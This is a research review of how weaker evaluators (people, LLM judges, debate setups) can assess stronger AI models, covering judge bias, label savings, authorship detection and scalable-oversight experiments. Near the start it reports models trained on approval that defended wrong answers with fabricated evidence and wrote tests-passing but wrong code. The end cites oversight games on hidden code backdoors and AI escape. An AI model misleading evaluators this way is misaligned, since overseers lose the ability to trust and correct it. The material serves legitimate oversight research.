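After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but could pass every test a student tried. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

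They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

These models were far weaker than current ones, and the judges had little time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill, so the experiment doesn't show how well a professional with an hour would have done. But it does show that approval rates can rise without the work improving, which matters for any preference-based benchmark if developers also train their models on such preferences.

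### Recognizing who wrote something

People often cannot tell whether a person or an AI system produced something. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, while six reported that people could tell the difference. Only 8 of the review's 34 estimates of accuracy were clearly above 50%.

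That count probably understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges, regardless of how many items each one judged. In one study, two people who assess university applications identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. They may have been exceptional, but they are very unlikely to have been guessing. Ramos's method still doesn't count their results as clearly above chance, because there were only two of them.

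In another study in the review, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Reviewers in several studies also thought the AI-written documents were better, even though they could not reliably identify them. They may have noticed a difference without knowing what caused it.

The ability to detect AI-generated portraits depends heavily on the judge. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people in their twenties separated real portraits from AI-generated ones with a d′ of about 2.4, and people in their sixties did much worse. Claude Fable 5 discriminated better than both groups, with a d′ of 3.4, but its criterion for calling a portrait fake was worse than that of the people in their twenties. It caught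 every AI-generated portrait but also called 23% of the real photographs fake, so its overall score was no higher than theirs.

With text, the best models can recognize much more. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, with no web access and no list of possible authors. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, and mistook one of 9,687 human texts for AI writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Naming an individual depends on having seen their writing before, and Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unknown writers.

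If any judge can reliably tell two kinds of text apart, the texts differ, even if other judges miss the difference. Desai and colleagues' results therefore rule out the idea that people fail to recognize AI writing because it is identical to human writing. They don't show which writing is better. To find out whether people also miss a difference in quality, researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as the tests that exposed the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

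A near tie is hard to interpret when the work has no such measure. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on a version of GDPval. In autumn 2026, its top three models came from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, with Elo ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each uncertain by about 26 points either way. If the 9-point gap between the top two were real, the better model would win 51.3% of the time. Detecting that with 80% power requires about 9,200 comparisons, which at GDPval's pace would take professionals more than 9,000 hours and would show only which model's work they prefer.

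## Language models grading stronger language models

Professionals are too slow and too expensive to grade all of a new model's answers, so developers often use another language model as the judge. The judge receives an instruction with the question, one or two answers and the standard to apply. It usually writes out some reasoning before giving a verdict. It may label a single answer valid or invalid, score it from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and as rewards in training. Some judges are general-purpose models, while others have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of good verdicts.

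Model judges also make the capability gap easier to study, because researchers can pair any judge with any judged model and test the judge on thousands of questions with known answers. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o hard questions several times each and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then made 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both from the same model so that a judge could not rely on differences in style. They expected a model that cannot reliably answer a question to also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

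In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran newer judges on the same benchmark. Under their scoring, GPT-4o picked the right answer 66.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. The formula for a choice between two items gives a d′ of about 0.6 for GPT-4o and about 2.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so their scores show how well a judge can grade weaker models.

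### Judges trained on older models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to a judge when the models it judges improve. The study used Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and divided openly available models into two groups. The older or smaller models solved about 25% of the problems on the first attempt, and the newer or larger ones about 45%. As in JudgeBench, each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

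The researchers fine-tuned three models as judges, each on about 70,000 pairs. They trained a judge to imitate GPT-4o explanations that had led to the right verdict, to prefer those explanations over ones that had led to the wrong verdict, or to do both. A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the combined method's results on problems the judges had not seen in training.

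| Judge | Trained on older models, judging older models | Trained on older models, judging newer models | Trained on newer models, judging newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In six of the nine, the retrained judge did better on the newer models' answers than the original judge had on the older ones.

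The newer answers seem to be harder to judge whatever the judge has learned. Before any fine-tuning, the same three models scored an average of 3.5 points lower on them, almost the same as the 3.6-point drop for the fine-tuned judges. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the judges' training had gone out of date. The gain from retraining, which averaged about 4 points, is better evidence that training on old examples puts a judge at a disadvantage.

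Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B were in the weaker group, so they were judging answers from more capable models. After retraining, they picked the right answer in both orders of presentation about 60% of the time, which shows a real but moderate ability to discriminate between stronger models' answers. However, retraining required tens of thousands of new answer pairs for which Singh and colleagues already knew the right answer. A developer whose newest model works on unsolved problems doesn't have such pairs.

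Unfamiliar questions lowered the score of the best judge, a retrained Mistral 24B, more than stronger answers did. It scored 81.3% on new answers to problems from its training and 71.1% on problems that were not in its training.

### A habit of approval

Asking a judge to pick the better of two answers doesn't show how readily it approves answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having judges assess one feedback comment at a time. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six took about 200 hours.

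Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If accepting a valid comment is a hit and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm, a judge with rates of 96% and 75% has

d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.75) = 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08.

This judge can distinguish valid comments from invalid ones to some extent, but it approves nearly everything. With its criterion halfway between the two curves, it would reject about 70% of the invalid comments, but also about 30% of the valid ones.

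The judges included some of the most capable models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, but it was about as good as the typical judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. Its d′ was 1.07, almost the same as the typical judge's.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved every comment without reading it would be right about 92.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for the typical judge.

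Combining the judges helped little. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any comment that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid, which caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.2. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

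A newer judge showed a milder form of the same bias on an easier task. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short answers to science questions and asked which of ten points each answer contained. Zhu had written the answers from a known list of points, replacing some of the missing ones with misleading sentences. The judge missed 0.1% of the points that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent, and nearly all of its mistakes were wrongly accepted points. These rates give a d′ of more than 4, although the figure is imprecise because the hit rate is so close to 100%.

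If a developer only wants to know what share of a model's answers are valid, it can correct for a known habit of approval. Let g be the true share of valid answers, h the judge's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge then accepts a share

A = g·h + (1 − g)·f,

which gives

g = (A − f) / (h − f).

If the typical judge above accepts 94% of a new model's comments, the corrected share is (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. Because h and f are close, an error of one point in A changes the result by nearly five points. Jain and colleagues reduced this noise by fitting the equation to all 14 judges at once. With human labels for five of the models, their estimate for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points, averaged over the possible choices of the sixth. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points. The method assumes a judge has the same h and f for every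 model it judges.

### Judges that share the judged model's mistakes

That assumption is doubtful, because judges tend to be more lenient with models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges use only their own knowledge to mark models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. The researchers also gave every model the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure its accuracy and identify its mistakes.

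Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. The judge greatly overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

To test whether this pattern was general, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. If two models answer shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions correctly and each question has m options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1). The second term is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

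A judge's marks correlated strongly with the judged model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. The likely reason is the one Dunning gave for human graders, who mark an answer right when it matches their own. A correlation cannot prove this, and Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

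They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so harder questions do not explain most of the trend. If the trend continues, a stronger judge will make fewer mistakes than a weaker one but share more of them with the model it judges.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on questions with two possible answers, mistakes shared by a judge and the models it grades can completely reverse the models' ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 questions right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A matches the judge on those 80 questions and on the 15 that both get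 wrong, so it scores 95. Model B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it shares just 5 mistakes with the judge.

A judge's error rate can matter less than whether its errors depend on the model it is judging. In one experiment, an artificial judge that had the right answer only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, preserved the ranking of real models almost perfectly.

### Why a judge can save at most half of the labels

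A developer can remove a judge's bias by checking some of its verdicts against trusted labels, which are reference answers from experts or another reliable source. Suppose that the judge has assessed a very large number of a model's answers and that experts have labelled n of them, chosen at random. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both for the experts and for the judge. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

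average verdict on all other answers + average of (label − verdict) on the n labelled answers.

The second term measures how far off the judge is and cancels its bias. A poor judge would add noise, so statisticians give its verdicts less weight when those verdicts correlate weakly with the labels.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. With labels alone, the variance of the estimate is g(1 − g)/n, where g is now the model's true accuracy. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the labels, so with the best weighting and unlimited verdicts the variance falls to (1 − ρ²)·g(1 − g)/n. This is the same variance that n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

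They then show that ρ² cannot exceed ½ if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches all 100 wrong answers, so its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers.

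| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 800 | 100 |
| 100 wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

Even this judge is right in only half of its rejections. For a table of this kind, ρ² is the squared difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the product of the four row and column totals:

ρ² = (800 × 100 − 100 × 0)² / (900 × 100 × 800 × 200) = 0.44.

Estimating the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.9 × 0.1/0.01², or 900, labels without the judge. Using the judge reduces this to 900 × (1 − 0.44), or about 500. A judge exactly as accurate as the model can make each label worth at most 2g labels used without a judge, where g is the model's accuracy. This limit is 1.8 here and approaches 2 as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

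Judges that tend to approve answers save far fewer labels, because they miss the wrong answers. For the typical judge of programming feedback, ρ² is about 0.06 when 7.5% of the comments are invalid, so using it would save about 6% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues found in experiments on a large multiple-choice test that judges rarely halved the number of labels needed unless they were assessing a much weaker model, and the saving was often far smaller.

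The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at the task. If answers are hard to find but easy to check, a less capable judge can be right more often in its verdicts than the model is in its answers, and the limit does not apply. The limit also does not apply to a model that is right less than half the time. The proof covers right-or-wrong scores, with the examples to label chosen at random. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, though only for the correction method described here. Estimating a model's accuracy topic by topic could cut the number of labels needed by more than half on topics where the judge is more accurate than the model, but this rarely happened in the experiments.

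Jain and colleagues needed no labels for the new model because they assumed that a judge treats new and old models alike. This does not contradict the theorem, because Dorner and colleagues measure the judge's bias separately for each model. The assumption worked well for the six models whose feedback on programming had expert labels. It is riskier for a model that makes new kinds of mistakes, and only labels for that model would reveal a failure.

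### Ranking models without any labels

If a judge does treat all models alike, it can rank them without any labels, however weak it is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove this for judges that give only two grades. The reason is visible in the earlier equation for the share of answers a judge accepts, which can also be written as

A = f + g·(h − f).

As long as the judge accepts valid answers at a higher rate (h) than invalid ones (f), a better model always has a higher acceptance rate. The developer can therefore rank the models without knowing h or f, but needs them to tell how good any of the models is.

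A weak judge needs many more answers than a perfect one to detect a difference between two models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. The typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study would accept 93.9% and 91.8% of their answers, so the 10-point gap would shrink to 2.1 points. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 155 answers from each model with a perfect judge and about 1,860 with this one. That may be affordable, since each verdict costs little.

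When a judge uses three or more grades, even an unlimited number of verdicts may not be enough to determine which of two models is better. Suppose the judge grades 100 answers from each model as poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades (poor, fair, good) | 9, 81, 10 | 26, 45, 29 |
| Average if every grade is right | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| Average if the judge calls a tenth of fair answers poor | 2.10 | 2.08 |

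In the last row, A gave 90 fair answers. The judge graded 81 of them "fair" and nine "poor", and those nine are all of A's "poor" grades. B gave 50 fair answers, and the judge graded 45 of them "fair" and five "poor", out of 26 "poor" grades for B in total. Correcting these errors helps A more because more of its answers are fair, and A overtakes B. Both explanations fit the grades exactly, and more grades from the same judge would only repeat the same proportions.

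According to Vossler and colleagues, developers can still use finer grades to rank two models when the grades are very different, because every plausible explanation of the grades puts the models in the same order. For closer cases, they recommend stating what is already known about the judge's likely errors and checking whether the ranking changes under other reasonable assumptions. Their results allow for a judge that is biased about its own answers, provided other judges can assess those answers, but not for the wider leniency toward similar models that Goel and colleagues found.

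### Consistent judges can be poor judges

Developers without trusted labels often check whether a judge is consistent instead. This is not enough, because a consistent judge can still be biased, as Norman and colleagues found when their most position-biased judge repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies tests and measurement, distinguishes reliability (how stable a measurement is) from validity (whether it measures the right thing).

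Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested the two separately. They gave seven model judges the same grading instructions in four versions: the original, one with spelling mistakes, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. A statistical model then estimated the quality that each judge saw in each item and how uncertain that estimate was. The reliability coefficient was

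variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates).

The coefficient approaches 1 when a judge clearly distinguishes between items. For judges of AI-generated and AI-edited images, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, well above the conventional minimum of 0.7. Yet on some of the image tasks, their scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings. The judges were therefore reliably measuring something other than the quality that people saw on those tasks. Their scores also varied with the wording of the instructions, so a high coefficient did not guarantee that a judge was stable in every respect.

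A low coefficient is just as hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that the coefficient also depends on how much the graded items differ, since no judge can find large differences among items of nearly equal quality. Six of the seven judges in Choi and colleagues' study had their lowest coefficient on the same criterion, whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a perfect judge would have had a low coefficient.

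Zhu demonstrated the problem with a related statistic, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the test-takers. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true answers. The near match was partly luck, because Haiku's mistakes clustered in a way that raised the figure. But in simulations of a judge with a fixed 4.7% error rate, changing only the variety of the graded answers moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

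Zhu therefore recommends checking a judge against trusted labels and reporting, for each line of the checklist, how often it wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. In Zhu's test, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, so rewriting those 5 might prevent many of the mistakes.

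## Weaker judges helped by debates between stronger models

A judge who can't find the mistakes in a stronger model's answer may still be able to check a mistake that someone else points out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate, in which two strong models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor accurately judge a stronger AI system. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

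### A critic points out a mistake

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming task called "Construct a tree". A tree is a set of points, or nodes, that branch out from a single root. A node's subtree is the node plus everything that branches from it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

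A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program that reported failure only if s was smaller than n. A weaker model acted as the judge. Without a critic, the judge tested the program on the examples supplied with the task and one trivial case, then accepted it.

In the debate, a critic from the stronger model also examined the program. It objected that the subtree sizes must add up to at least 2n − 1, and gave a case in which the program would fail. The smallest sum comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has n nodes and the other n − 1 subtrees have one each, for a total of 2n − 1. With three nodes, the only possible shapes are a star, with a sum of 5, and a chain, with a sum of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. No three-node tree has a sum of 3, but the program goes ahead if someone asks for one, because the requested sum is not smaller than the number of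 nodes. The judge worked through the bound and a case like this one, and rejected the program.

Debate relies on such differences in difficulty. Writing a correct program takes more skill than adding up the subtrees of a three-node tree. Supporters of debate also hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent needs to expose only one flaw in a false answer. Debate helps less when an answer is bad for reasons that can't be reduced to a small check, as with a research plan that is sound in every detail but not worth carrying out.

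### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first successful experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they could not read, with help from debaters or consultants who could. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart.

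Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used models that were better at arguing. The judge chose between two answers, and a tool checked whether the models' quotations came from the story.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. The model judges scored 54%, which means they accepted the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive but more accurate when debaters were, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more.

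In these experiments, the judge lacked information rather than skill, and a confirmed quotation could supply some of that information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat having them answer alone.

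Assigning the consultant a random side also makes consultancy look worse than it usually is in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. That model normally argues for the answer it chose itself, which is called open consultancy. If the model is usually right, the person can do fairly well by believing it, so open consultancy is harder for debate to beat.

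### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming and logic problems. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The critic was free to agree with the answer. Computers could check every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

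They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for approving everything. Let C be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, R the number of wrong answers that it rejects, and M the number of mistaken verdicts. Then

macro-F1 = ½ · [2C/(2C + M) + 2R/(2R + M)].

If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it rejects none of the 30 wrong answers.

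The table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself and how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1. The last column is based on a review of cases where the judge's verdict was correct, and shows how often the judge did its own checking.

| Debater | Judge | Debater solved | Judge solved | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
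| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. With simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, so gains range from roughly 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from judges catching wrong answers. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before.

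Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions are met: the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarizing it. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, or better by less than one point. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for the critic to help.

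One failed debate shows why the judge has to check the code. A program gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic correctly said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently dismissed the objection after writing out a table that showed the program treating 0 as a special case, although no line of the program did this.

A judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as one who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by asking for a single critique.

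The two conditions are plausible, but five pairs are weak evidence for them. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The same two pairs also failed both conditions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether each condition matters separately. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and note that the successful pairs were also the most capable.

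With a critic's help, the judges in the successful pairs scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had copied it. The reviewed transcripts suggest that these judges did their own checking. But the critics had no instruction or incentive to mislead them, and the judges may be worse at recognizing false objections than at verifying true ones.

### People and models judging the same debates

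*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments by people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates. The researchers selected people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed.

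Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. A group that scored below 50% by guessing would probably score closer to 50% if it guessed again, so the debate may not have caused the whole gain. But accuracy also rose in two other groups that read debates before discussing them, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which makes it more likely that the debates helped.

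Even so, 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable, because it means picking the false statement more than four times in ten (a d′ of about 0.27). The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 68%. A majority vote would need about 70 such judges to be right 90% of the time if their errors were independent, which they would not be if the judges read the same misleading argument.

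Small panels did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority of three independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be about as accurate. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 63% when people discussed the debate with others. Confident judgments were more accurate. People were at least 85% confident in about a quarter of their judgments, and 75% of those were right.

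Most model judges gained little, and some did worse. The table compares people with models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

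Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title therefore describes which judges improve, not which are most accurate. The larger models still ended up far more accurate than the people, so a developer choosing a judge for these questions would do better with almost any of them than with a person.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the models already knew most of the facts. A debate about supersonic airliners can teach a person something new, but it can teach little to a model that has read about them in training. This would also explain why model judges gained so much in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where they could not have known the contents of the hidden story.

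To study models that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false belief. This is a poor imitation of a mistaken person. They told these models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may only have been following instructions. The results varied widely. Starting with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

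The size of the capability gap may matter too. Carro and colleagues note that in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. An intermediate gap might therefore work best. That fits the losses of Gemma, which is much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and of Claude Sonnet 4, which is fairly close to it. But people probably had the largest gap of all on these topics and still improved, so the gap can't be the whole explanation.

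Panels of models did not solve the problem. Seven judges were no more accurate than three, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions, models tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. When all seven members of a panel were copies of the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also gave their members different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

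### Judges who already know what the model thinks

Evaluators often see a model's answer before they check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people who know the model is right most of the time. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to a model that was right on 75% of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers.

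Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other participants, but they deferred to the model less and did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers' research made them more confident in an answer even when it was wrong, probably because they took support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. They scored 74%, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to look up. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the answers scored 73%. Two of these ten did better than all 106 freelancers, but ten people are too few to show that people judge better without help.

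The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that a model is right on a share g of two-choice questions, and that the judge rejects a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. Compared with accepting everything, the judge gains (1 − g)·a and loses g·b. Checking therefore improves accuracy only if

a/b > g/(1 − g).

To improve the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, the judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. A judge with a d′ of 1 and the best possible criterion could raise the first model's accuracy from 75% to about 78%. For every 10,000 answers from the second model, the same judge would correct about four wrong answers and overturn about three right ones, a net gain of about one.

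Overall accuracy is a poor goal for someone overseeing a very good model. A more sceptical judge would be less accurate overall but would catch more wrong answers, which may be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of fact, the people working with the model did worse when they talked to it for longer. They may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew the answers to and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy will help less as models come to know everything their judges know.

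### Success at larger capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to catch or stop the other. Each model received two Elo ratings, like those used in chess, one as an overseer and one as an opponent.

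The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected three stages. Models below some level of general ability can't play the game, so their game ratings stay flat. Above that level, game ratings rise in a straight line with general ability until models play as well as the game allows, then flatten again. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

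The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
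| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their lower rates may reflect more real discrimination.

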